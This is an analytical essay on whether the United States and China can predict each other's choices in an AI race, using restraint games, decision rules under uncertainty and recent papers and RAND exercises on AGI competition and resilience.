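If the analysts had reported 70 per cent, restraint would have been worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. Washington would have held back, Beijing would have seen this and done the same, and each side would have got 4. China's preferences are the same in both cases, so each side loses half of that payoff because the American estimate was ten percentage points lower.

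Pessimistic analysts also look good afterwards. If Beijing races, an analyst who gave restraint a 10 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), and one who gave it 60 per cent gets 0.36. An agency that promotes its most accurate forecasters will promote the first, even if her forecast helped to start the race. The agency can't tell from her record whether Beijing would have raced anyway or was provoked, because nobody saw what it would have done if Washington had held back.

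Even a false belief can do this damage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries about instability if one of the two governments comes to believe its rival has almost built superintelligence. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive war.

The "missile gap" of the Cold War is a possible example. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence agencies believed it had only 10 to 25 launchers in place. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook it in intercontinental missiles. American fear may have helped cause the Soviet build-up, but the Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War blamed much of it on their own weapons industry.

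### Can we still put a probability on the rival's move?

In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a player should treat an opponent's move like any other unknown event, by putting a probability on it and choosing the best reply. An official in the restraint game would then only need to judge whether the chance that Beijing would show restraint was above two thirds. Useful evidence might include how Beijing had answered earlier American concessions, and whether it was keeping chips and staff ready for a sprint.

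John Harsanyi, who founded the theory of games with hidden information, replied that Kadane and Larkey's method wastes what a player knows about the opponent's rationality. His objection is good when rational play leads to a single answer, as it would if racing were best whatever the other side did. In the restraint game, a rational opponent might race or hold back, so the method wastes very little.

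Another objection is that the official can never finish the calculation. Whether Beijing shows restraint depends on how likely it thinks American restraint is. That estimate depends on what Beijing thinks Washington expects Beijing to do, and so on without end.

This regress doesn't rule out assigning a probability. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that such endless chains of belief can be described consistently. People also rarely follow them far. When Rosemarie Nagel asked people in the 1990s to guess two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses, many reasoned only one or two steps ahead. But the regress does mean that we can't work out the probability from the two sides' preferences alone, because the same preferences can be consistent with everybody expecting restraint or everybody expecting a race.

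The official therefore needs evidence of what the rival expects. A range of 75 to 90 per cent would justify restraint, but a range of 50 to 80 per cent would leave the choice open, because it includes numbers both above and below two thirds.

### How slight doubt can favour racing

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that slight doubt about the payoffs can determine which of the two outcomes occurs. In the restraint game, such doubt would arise if each government measured the value of mutual restraint with a small private error, while the other payoffs stayed the same.

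A government that measured less than 3 would race whatever it expected the other to do, because racing would be the better reply to either move. One that measured just over 3 must allow roughly an even chance that the other measured less and will race. It would hold back only if it were almost certain that the other would too, so it also races. A government that measured slightly more can work this out, so it races as well, and the same reasoning applies to each higher measurement up to 5, where an even chance that the other will restrain is enough to justify restraint. Since the true value is 4, both governments race, although both would be better off if both restrained.

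This result depends on the errors being private. If both governments watched the same inspections and each knew that the other had seen them, the chain of doubt might never start. Few cabinets would reason through so many steps, but a simpler calculation also favors racing. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and treats the two moves as equally likely, can expect a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing.

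Restraint can also be the better choice if holding back alone is less dangerous. If inspectors would catch a cheating rival early enough for the side that held back to get 1.5 instead of 0, each side would need only a one-in-three chance that the other would hold back to prefer restraint. At even odds, restraint would be worth 2.75, while racing would still be worth 2.5.

### What recent models of AI rivalry assume and find

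*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when AI rivalry becomes a game like this one. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both also lose *c*, which stands for disasters such as losing control of the AI. If only one accelerates, the other still wins with probability *x*, which is less than half.

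If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, each country does best by accelerating whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off going slowly but neither has a reason to. If *c* is greater, it is stable for both to accelerate and also stable for both to go slowly. For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the threshold for *c* is 2.

| Payoff to a country | Shared cost *c* = 1 | Shared cost *c* = 3 |
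|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 3 | 1 |

With a cost of 1, we could predict acceleration from the payoffs alone. With a cost of 3, a country should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, as in the restraint game. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and agree about the benefits and risks, but they acknowledge that different perceptions could change the countries' choices.

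*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow most if the two cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. In such a game, a player doesn't need any belief about the rival's choice, because defecting is best against either move. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each increases the incentive to compete. Risks that build up for everyone, such as the misuse or misalignment of AI, could make cooperation possible.

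Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repeated play. In their version, the threat of future acceleration can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the countries earn more in the meantime when both go slowly than when both accelerate.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, a state either pauses or races, and a state that wins the race has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

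For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give the following results when there is little uncertainty about the technology:

- If losing control costs less than about 1.6, both race.
- If it costs between about 1.6 and 8.9, both pausing and both racing are stable. They call this the Trust world.
- If it costs more than about 8.9, both pause, because each would pause even if the other raced.

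Doubling the technological uncertainty moves the boundaries of the Trust world to about 0.8 and 2.2. At a cost of 3, both states would then pause, whereas before there were two possible outcomes. Being less sure about the technology can therefore make a rival easier to predict. When one state is ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of losing control as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. Those differences could matter a great deal. In the low-uncertainty example, one government that puts the cost at 1 is enough to start a race, because it will race whatever it expects its rival to do. A rival that puts the cost at 3 would gladly join a mutual pause, but it will also race if it knows the first government will.

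They do argue that states increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful, citing open letters, polls and new safety institutes. Much of this evidence is American or British, and it includes Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, but its signature doesn't show how much advantage it would give up to avoid those risks.

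*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the most detailed of these models. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

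They compare racing at full speed with "pacing", in which level firms keep to the speed of safety research. With one set of their numbers, restraint again benefits a firm only if its rival joins in. Level firms each get 0.40 times their initial rate of profit if both pace and 0.345 times if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340 times, so it would do slightly better to race at once.

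The firms know each other's payoffs, and in equilibrium each correctly anticipates the other's strategy. In the basic model, they can also see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new systems for a fixed time before deploying them. At moderate levels of risk, pacing can survive only if this delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone responds. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop but never restart. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. If they can't monitor each other well, each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

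Three of these models can be compared by how dangerous racing is.

| Model | Low danger | Moderate danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Both accelerate | Either outcome is stable | Either outcome is stable |
| Roussel and colleagues, for evenly matched states | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Racing is stable; lasting restraint is not | Either outcome is stable | Pacing is stable; racing is not |

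The models differ when the danger is high because they assume different things about what one side's restraint achieves. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a single accelerating country exposes everyone to the full harm, so a country gains no safety by going slowly alone. In the other two, one side's restraint can still make disaster less likely.

The models therefore support the deep-uncertainty view only in part. If both governments think racing is fairly safe, we can predict a race without knowing what they expect of each other. In two of the models, we can also predict restraint if both think racing is dangerous enough. In the cases between, the outcome depends on what each expects of the other, and we can't tell from any of the models how likely Washington or Beijing is to be in such a case.

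### Did chip controls and talk of a race change China's aims?

If China's choices depend in practice on what it expects from the United States, American policy should have changed what China is trying to do. The clearest case is the chip controls that began in October 2022. Some people think the controls drove China to build its own chips, and others think they only sped up an existing plan.

China was trying to build up its chip industry eight years before the American controls on AI chips, so the controls can't have created that aim. In 2014 Beijing set up a national investment fund for the industry, with about 139 billion yuan. The following year, the industrial plan *Made in China 2025* called for the country to make 70 per cent of its core components and key materials by 2025.

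They may have strengthened it. A second fund in 2019 had about 204 billion yuan, 47 per cent more than the first. A third, in 2024, had 344 billion, an increase of 69 per cent. Another 47 per cent increase would have brought it to only about 300 billion. The comparison is rough, because the second fund may itself have been partly a response to American pressure. Washington had already cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American parts in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019.

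The controls probably had more effect on Chinese companies. For years, officials had wanted them to use Chinese chips, but many AI developers preferred Nvidia's, which were better and had more mature software. Once Washington could cut off the supply, the companies had their own reason to look for alternatives. Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s since Washington approved their sale, which suggests that easing the controls doesn't simply undo their effect. The low orders also fit the view that Beijing wanted self-reliance all along.

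So the controls probably made China's existing aim of self-reliance in chips more urgent, especially for companies. But that aim doesn't imply a plan to reach AGI first, since a government that mainly wanted AI in factories and hospitals would also want chips that a foreign government couldn't withhold. The controls may have given China more reason to build up its ability to race later without making it decide to race.

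The effect of race talk is harder to trace. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a story about an AI race has become established in the United States, though China isn't clearly acting as if it were racing to superintelligence. They cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes that story almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating the Chinese threat for their own benefit. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

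Beijing used competitive language before this talk spread, seeking a "first-mover advantage" in AI in its 2017 plan. But the plan didn't describe a race to superintelligence, so Ó hÉigeartaigh could still be largely right about where that story came from.

A self-fulfilling race would need two steps. Americans would have to act on a belief that China was racing, and China would then have to race because of what they did. Good evidence supports the first step. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Trump's administration has cited the danger of falling behind to argue against regulation. But the United States also wanted to lead for commercial and military reasons. It has also loosened some chip controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it hasn't consistently tried to race.

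There is much less evidence for the second step. Rendall and colleagues only predict that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. China's promise in March 2026 to study very large computing clusters fits that prediction, but it also fits a government that just wanted to keep its options open. By late 2026 American talk of a race had probably affected American policy more than Chinese aims.

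### How Americans responded to an imagined Chinese project

RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise tested how Americans might respond if they learned that China had decided to race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. Participants advised the American president after intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later in the exercise, a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold amounting to AGI and asked the government for direct support.

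The report of China's decision did not settle what the United States should do, because participants still had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were technically believable. They also disagreed about the stakes. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to favour speeding up American work or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety risks were drawn to actions that might give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

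Roussel and colleagues' model takes as given the harm from losing control and the advantage of winning. If well-informed Americans disagree so strongly about these values, it is unrealistic to assume that two governments agree on them.

The exercise also shows the problem from Beijing's side. A Chinese analyst trying to predict Washington's response to a $200 billion project might have found no American plan to steal, because the response would have depended on who made the decision and what they believed about AGI.

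This evidence is only suggestive. Every participant was advising an American president, so the exercise can't show how Chinese leaders would have reacted to either kind of response. It was part of a larger series that Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes as 52 sessions of about two hours each, across nine scenarios. The series is meant to prepare officials for a crisis rather than predict one, and a two-hour discussion is very different from months of argument between real departments.

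### Estimating the rival's response instead of its plan

If the rival will react to what we do, there is no single probability that it will race. We need a separate estimate for each policy we might adopt. To use invented numbers, an analyst might put the chance of Chinese restraint at 30 per cent if Washington only announces a limit, 75 per cent if it also admits inspectors and 5 per cent if it carries on training. On the payoffs in the restraint game, the announcement would be worth 1.2 to Washington, the inspected limit 3 and carrying on about 2.05. Averaging the three probabilities would hide how much China's choice depends on Washington's policy, which is what Washington most needs to know.

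This dependence can make the rival easier to predict. Suppose that in the restraint game we move first, the rival can see our move, and we can't quickly reverse it. The rival will answer restraint with restraint, because 4 is better than 3, and racing with racing, because 2 is better than 0. We can predict both responses from its preferences, even though it had no plan before we moved. Hidden training or an easily broken promise would bring the uncertainty back, because the rival would again have to guess what we were doing.

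Governments also reveal their responses more often than their ultimate aims. In December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In October 2025, Beijing expanded its controls on rare earths ten days after Washington issued the rule on part-owned companies that it later suspended. An analyst could have learned from such episodes to expect retaliation against new American restrictions, even with no view on whether Xi wanted AGI.

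But in these cases Beijing was retaliating against pressure, and we can't infer from that how it would respond to restraint. A limit on training would be a new kind of policy, and Beijing's response might depend on whether it saw the limit as a concession, a trick or a sign of weakness.

A short trial limit would provide some direct evidence. But a rival that held back for three months might still race during a two-year limit, because it would have much more to gain.

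## When does the answer change which strategy to choose?

After a trial limit of a few months, a government may still be unsure whether its rival would hold back for two years. It can sometimes choose well despite this doubt, because it only needs to know whether the probability of exploitation is above or below a threshold that depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

Let *q* be the probability that the rival exploits a particular two-year limit. The payoffs below are invented, and 0 stands for the government's current position.

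| Choice | If the rival would reciprocate a limit | If the rival would exploit a limit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit training | 6 | −24 | 6 − 30*q* |
| Race | −4 | −9 | −4 − 5*q* |

Racing is expensive and dangerous, so it leaves the government worse off either way, and more so if the rival is eager to get ahead. If *q* is the probability that the rival is eager, the expected result of the limit is 6 × (1 − *q*) − 24 × *q*, or 6 − 30*q*. Racing and the limit are equally good when *q* is 0.40, and the limit is better below that.

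People dispute the payoffs as well as the probability. If the government would lose 44 from exploitation instead of 24, the threshold falls to 22 per cent. If it would lose only 14, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. Two advisers who both put *q* at 35 per cent could therefore give opposite advice if only one of them believes in a decisive strategic advantage. Predd and colleagues report that participants in the RAND exercise on a Chinese AGI project saw this problem and wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting first-mover advantage.

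Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Mutual restraint is also the best result in the table, but whether a government should restrain itself depends on what its rival will do, as in the restraint game.

### When does a range of estimates settle the choice?

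Suppose the government's analysts can't agree on *q* but agree on a range that contains every figure a competent person could defend. A Bayesian picks one figure from the range. Someone using maximin compares the worst expected result of each choice, and someone using minimax regret compares the most each choice could fall short of the better one.

| Defensible range for *q* | Limit is worth | Racing is worth | Bayesian using the middle of the range | Maximin | Minimax regret |
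|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30% | 3 to −3 | −4.5 to −5.5 | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| 50 to 80% | −9 to −18 | −6.5 to −8 | Race | Race | Race |
| 20 to 50% | 0 to −9 | −5 to −6.5 | Limit | Race | Limit |
| 0 to 100% | 6 to −24 | −4 to −9 | Race | Race | Race |

In the first two rows, one choice is better at every defensible value of *q*, so the government can choose without settling whether *q* is risk or Knightian uncertainty.

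The argument affects the choice when the range of probabilities runs from 20 to 50 per cent. A Bayesian who settles on 35 per cent expects −4.5 from the limit and −5.75 from racing, so she chooses the limit. Someone using maximin compares the choices at 50 per cent, where both do worst. The limit is worth −9 there and racing −6.5, so the maximin choice is to race.

A government using minimax regret would limit its training, as the Bayesian would, because limiting has the smaller maximum regret. If it limits, its regret is largest, at 2.5, when *q* is 50 per cent, because it gets −9 and could have had −6.5. If it races, its regret is largest, at 5, when *q* is 20 per cent, because it gets −5 and could have had 0.

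If the analysts can't rule out any value of *q*, racing is the better choice under both robust rules. The limit could be worth as little as −24, while racing is never worth less than −9. The largest regret is 15 for the limit and 10 for racing.

"Use a robust rule" is incomplete advice, because maximin and minimax regret disagree in the case where the government most needs help. Maximin depends only on the top of the range, and it would select the limit if analysts could rule out everything above 40 per cent. Minimax regret depends on both ends. In this example, it selects the same option as a Bayesian who uses the midpoint whenever the range includes the threshold, so a strategist who rejects probabilities and adopts minimax regret may still act much like the Bayesians she disagrees with.

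Partial estimates also help the robust rules. Under minimax regret, racing was the better choice when the range was 0 to 100 per cent, but the limit was better once the range was narrowed to 20 to 50 per cent, even though nobody had justified an exact figure.

### How much is it worth to know the rival's choice?

Suppose a spy could tell the government, before it decided, what the rival would do. The government would limit its training if the rival was going to reciprocate and race if not. With *q* at 35 per cent, its expected payoff would be 0.65 × 6 − 0.35 × 9, or 0.75. Without the spy, its better choice is to limit training, which has an expected payoff of −4.5. The information is therefore worth 5.25, more than the 1.25 difference in expected payoff between limiting and racing without it.

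Someone who refuses to pick a figure for *q* between 20 and 50 per cent can still agree that the spy's report is worth paying for. The report is worth 3 if *q* is 20 per cent, 6 if it is 40 and 5 if it is 50, and it is worth at least 3 across the range. A government using maximin would pay up to 5, because the report raises its worst expected result from −6.5 to −1.5.

One exception is that maximin treats the report as worthless if the government can't rule out any value of *q*. The worst possibility is then a rival that is certain to exploit the limit, and against such a rival the government would race and get −9 whether or not it had a spy. Under maximin, the government that knows least therefore has no incentive to learn more, which is a good reason not to use the rule on a completely open question. Minimax regret avoids this problem, since a government using it would give up as much as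 10 in payoff for the report.

Real intelligence is less reliable. If an agency correctly identifies either kind of rival 80 per cent of the time, its report is worth about 2.9 when *q* is 35 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy the report is worth about 0.55. At 55 per cent it is worth nothing, because a warning would raise *q* only to just under 40 per cent, and the government would choose the limit whatever the agency reported.

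Learning what the rival will do is also different from refining an estimate of *q*. If the range is 10 to 30 per cent, a study that narrows it to exactly 20 has no value for this decision, because the government would limit its training anyway. Information from a spy who knew the rival's choice would still be worth between 1.5 and 4.5, because the government could race in the cases where the limit would have failed.

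All of this assumes the rival has made a choice. If it hasn't, the government would do better to spend the money on inspectors and on monitoring the rival's data centres once the limit takes effect.

### Can a number mislead the people who use it?

In 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send Navy SEALs to a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be hiding. The leader of the CIA team was 95 per cent sure that bin Laden was there. Most others said about 80 per cent, and some said 40 or 30. Obama called it a coin toss and later complained that he had been given "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

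In *Radical uncertainty and pragmatism* (2024), Janice Gross Stein, a University of Toronto political scientist who studies how leaders perceive threats, uses this story to argue against Bayesian methods. She argues that turning a belief into a number creates false precision and makes leaders think they are managing a known risk. She thinks that if a leader asked how likely Xi Jinping was to attack Taiwan in the next decade, an honest analyst would answer "I do not know".

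The numbers in the story seem to have shown the uncertainty fairly well. A president who hears estimates from 30 to 95 per cent can see that his advisers disagree, which he might have missed if they had all said "probably". Obama also needed to know whether the disagreement mattered. If the raid was worth attempting at any chance above 25 per cent (an invented threshold), every adviser's figure supported it. The disagreement was a serious problem if the raid needed a 60 per cent chance, because the estimates fell on both sides of that threshold.

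Stein makes a better point when she notes that Obama's advisers didn't separate how likely they thought it was that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound from how much they trusted that estimate. An adviser who says 80 per cent after years of tracking a courier should count for more than one who says it on a hunch. Advisers could solve much of this problem by reporting a range or a separate level of confidence.

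Her other worry is overconfidence. People correct their estimates when feedback is quick and clear, but in an uncertain world it comes slowly, so they can stay overconfident for a long time. The Canadian analysts whose forecasts did so well were underconfident, but most of their questions resolved within months. A government might get only one chance to learn whether a rival would exploit a limit on the way to superintelligence, and by then it would be too late to recalibrate.

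In the example, overconfidence does the most damage when it puts the whole range on one side of the threshold. Suppose the evidence supports 20 to 50 per cent, but an agency that wants to sound authoritative reports 30 to 38. All three methods then recommend the limit, and the president never learns that a reasonable analyst might have advised racing. One safeguard is to work out the threshold first, then ask whether anyone competent would defend a figure on the other side. This doesn't require a single agreed probability, so a Bayesian and a believer in deep uncertainty could both do it.

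### Can a worst case justify anything?

Racing was the maximin choice in the example because the limit had the worst outcome in the table. But racing could also lead to the preventive war that Patell and Guest worry about. If we add that war to the table as a loss of 40 for the racing government, the maximin choice becomes the limit. If we then add a secret foreign project that uses the limit to achieve permanent domination, a loss of 100, the maximin choice is racing again. We can add either event, and so reverse the choice, without showing that it is likely.

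Gluck (2023) raises a similar objection to realist theorists of international politics in *What Makes a State Rational?*, a review for the legal website Lawfare. Gluck cites the political scientist Stephen Brooks, who observes that for these theorists the mere possibility of conflict is enough to keep a state on guard. Gluck replies that some threats are plainly more likely than others, and that the United States would do better to prepare for terrorist attacks than for a British invasion of Massachusetts.

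To stop worst cases from multiplying, a planner has to leave some out, usually because they are too unlikely, so choosing scenarios reintroduces a judgment of probability. For example, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper on AI and national resilience, sets aside human extinction and radical abundance to study four futures in between. Jackson grants that the extremes could happen and gives good reasons for studying the middle, but also describes a future of frequent AI accidents as likely, which is a probability estimate even without a number.

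Defenders of robust rules can reply that leaving out a British invasion takes much less knowledge than defending a figure of 35 per cent. This is a good reply when nearly everyone agrees that a scenario is negligible. It helps less with superintelligence, because strategists disagree about whether to take the scenario seriously. Some consider a decisive strategic advantage the main danger and others think it is close to fantasy, so a planner who includes that scenario has effectively sided with the first group.

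Minimax regret also has a weakness, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule selects. Suppose the government knows nothing about *q*, so the rule selects racing. An official then proposes sharing all American research with the rival, which would be worth 14 if the rival reciprocated and −60 if it didn't. The proposal is too dangerous to adopt, since its largest regret is 51. But with it on the list, racing could fall 18 short of the best option instead of 10. The limit's largest regret is still 15, so the rule now selects the limit.

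It is hard to see why a rejected proposal should affect the choice between two others, even though a defender of minimax regret might say that the government has given up something valuable if sharing would have worked. Officials who use minimax regret could check whether its recommendation changes when they remove the options they would never take.

### Would it be enough to act on a credible theory?

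Some scholars think governments should use neither probabilities nor robust rules. In *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) argue that a decision is rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from genuine deliberation. They call a theory credible if its assumptions are realistic, its logic is consistent and the evidence supports it. They reject the usual test, whether leaders maximise expected utility, because they think nobody can determine the probabilities of events in world politics. Rosato also doubts that great powers can read each other's intentions. By their own test, Mearsheimer and Rosato find that most states are rational most of the time.

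This standard doesn't settle the test question. According to Gluck's summary, they accept theories from three families as credible: realism, liberalism and constructivism. A realist adviser could recommend racing because states compete for power to survive. A liberal adviser could recommend the limit because institutions can make cooperation worthwhile. If the two still disagree after an open debate, the president can pick either theory and count as rational. A government could therefore meet the standard whichever choice it made, because the standard is about how it reached the decision.

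The president also can't avoid weighing the theories. Suppose the realist theory implies a 70 per cent chance of exploitation and the liberal one 20 per cent. The limit is better only if the president gives the realist theory less than a 40 per cent chance of being right. Simply choosing the realist theory leads to the same decision as being certain it is right, but doesn't show how much doubt would change that decision.

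Gluck doubts that acting on a theory differs from maximising expected utility, since both involve judging from evidence what is likely. Political psychologists have also criticised the book. *How Political Psychologists Think* (Critical Review, 2024) argues that Mearsheimer and Rosato mistake changes to particular modelling assumptions for a rejection of rationality in general. It adds that defining rationality by "credible theories" has conceptual problems, and that some of the book's claims go beyond its evidence.

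In their book, Mearsheimer and Rosato count Russia's 2022 decision to invade Ukraine as rational. Gluck finds little support for the claim that the Kremlin deliberated properly, and cites evidence that many senior officials didn't know about the plan and that others kept bad news from Putin. If scholars can't agree afterwards on whether a government deliberated, its rivals will find it very hard to use the standard in advance.

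The proposal does help in practice, because advisers who state their theories have to explain *why* a rival would exploit a limit, and others can then look for evidence against that explanation. A bare figure of 35 per cent gives them little to test.

### Could governments learn by small experiments?

Stein's proposal comes from pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that judges beliefs by how well they work in practice. She thinks leaders facing radical uncertainty should take a small step, see what happens and adjust, an approach she calls "learning by doing".

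Her main example is how President Biden armed Ukraine. Biden began by stating publicly that the United States would not send troops to fight, try to remove Putin from power or encourage Ukrainian strikes beyond Ukraine's borders. Within those limits, Washington and its allies moved from portable missiles to rocket artillery, armoured vehicles, air defences and tanks, and then to missiles that could reach Crimea and training on F-16 fighters. At each stage officials waited to see how Russia reacted. Russia made threats but didn't attack NATO or use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Biden relaxed one of the original limits by giving Ukraine limited permission to fire American weapons into Russia.

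Stein concludes that the strategy worked in the first two years of the war, although Ukraine got its weapons more slowly than it wanted. But nobody knows what Russia would have done if the weapons had arrived sooner. The delay was wise if Russia would have responded violently to a sudden change, but if Russia was never going to escalate, much of the delay wasted time and Ukrainian lives.

Stein acknowledges a more serious problem, which is that a rival may hide its red lines, change them or not know them until someone crosses one. She quotes Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, who warned that a government advancing in small steps probably won't know when it has crossed a red line. Earlier steps that caused no serious escalation are weak evidence that the next one is safe. Stein describes roughly ten steps in the supply of weapons. Even if each had carried an independent 26 per cent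 chance of serious escalation, all ten would have passed without it about one time in twenty.

A trial limit is the natural way to test a rival's intentions. Suppose half of the rivals that would exploit a two-year limit would also be caught exploiting the trial, and that a rival that would reciprocate is never wrongly suspected. If the trial passes without incident, the range for *q* falls from 20 to 50 per cent to about 11 to 33 per cent. The whole range is then below the threshold, so the dispute about *q* no longer affects the choice. But if only one in ten of the exploiting rivals would be caught, the range falls only to 18 to 47 per cent, and the dispute still matters.

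Stein presents learning by doing as an alternative to Bayesian analysis, but interpreting an experiment requires the same judgment a Bayesian makes about how differently the two kinds of rival would behave. Her method's advantage is that it produces evidence about this rival and this policy, which no study of past cases can do.

The method also works only if mistakes are small enough to survive. A three-month trial with chips and staff on standby probably meets that condition. An experiment in racing may not, if building too many data centres would provoke the rival into sabotage or war.

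### Strategies meant to work whatever the rival does

Some recent AI strategies try to make the government's choice depend less on the rival. One is *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which RAND published in April. Frelinger and Mueller warn that an all-out race for AGI would be dangerous for the United States. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons. They want to avoid disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes".

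Rideout is not a plan to win the race or to slow it down, so it doesn't tell a government whether to limit training. But it could change the payoffs. Suppose such a programme costs 1 whatever happens. If the rival exploits a limit, the programme reduces the damage by 10, and if the government races against such a rival, it reduces the damage by 2. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Choice, with the programme | If the rival would reciprocate a limit | If the rival would exploit a limit |
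|---|---|---|
| Limit training | 5 | −15 |
| Race | −5 | −8 |

The threshold rises from 40 to about 59 per cent. A range of 20 to 50 per cent now lies entirely below it, so maximin selects the limit, as the other two methods do. The government has learned nothing new about its rival, but the dispute no longer affects the choice because a mistake would do less harm. If the analysts can't rule out any value of *q*, maximin still selects racing, because the limit's worst outcome (−15) is worse than racing's (−8).

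The strategy still makes assumptions about the rival. Deterrence works only on a government that can see an attack would fail and cares about failing. Countermeasures help only if the rival's new weapons are detected before it can win with them, and a sudden leap to superintelligence might not leave enough time. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique, adds that Beijing might see the protection of American data centres as preparation for a breakout. It offers no evidence of how Chinese officials have reacted, but the concern is reasonable, because an aggressive government would also want to protect its data centres before a breakout.

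RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six types of national strategy and ends with several "no-regret steps", which are meant to be worth taking under any strategy. Strictly speaking, such a step must leave the government no worse off whatever happens. The programme above fails that test because it wastes 1 if the rival reciprocates. For a government that limits its training, the programme is worth adopting only if the chance of exploitation is above 10 per cent, so the government still has to estimate what the rival will do, though only roughly.

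The resilience Jackson argues for is closer to a no-regret step, because it addresses accidents and misuse that could happen even if no foreign government meant harm. Better defences against disease, for example, would be useful even if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen. Most of these measures also work even if nobody knows whether an incident came from a foreign government, a criminal or a faulty AI agent.

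Jackson describes resilience as a companion to Rideout. Rideout covers the sprint to AGI, and resilience covers the "marathon" afterwards, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI and bear the costs of its accidents. In one illustration, a country that loses the sprint eventually overtakes the winner because its AI accidents cost 5 per cent less. To see how, suppose AI brings each country 100 a year and accidents cost the winner 95. The winner gains 5 a year, and the runner-up, whose accidents cost 90.25, gains 9.75. If the winner had a two-year head start, the runner-up would catch up a little over two years after it began.

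The result depends heavily on accidents using up nearly all the benefits. If accidents took only 20 a year from the winner, the runner-up would save just 1 a year and need 160 years to catch up. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when AI does little damage.

Jackson's argument also leaves out the rivals that worry strategists most. The four futures exclude a first mover that gains a massive and durable advantage. For simplicity, Jackson sets aside "spoilers", countries that would not tolerate another country's AI monopoly and would try to deny that country the benefits. A country that comes second in developing AI can come out ahead in the long run only if the first lets it keep competing. A government that feared domination, or a preventive attack on its own data centres, would still need to estimate its rival's intentions.

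Mazarr states such assumptions more openly. His "Resilient Equilibrium" combines resilience, promises not to attack the other side's AI projects, continued investment in American AI, and better intelligence on China's. It depends on his judgment that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and that leaders on both sides will notice this. He cites reports that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, but accepts that this could change if a single clear threshold appeared. He expects intelligence on AI to become more important than reporting on foreign armies. His strategy needs it partly to detect whether Beijing has begun to fear sudden defeat, because promises and hardened data centres might then fail to prevent an attack.
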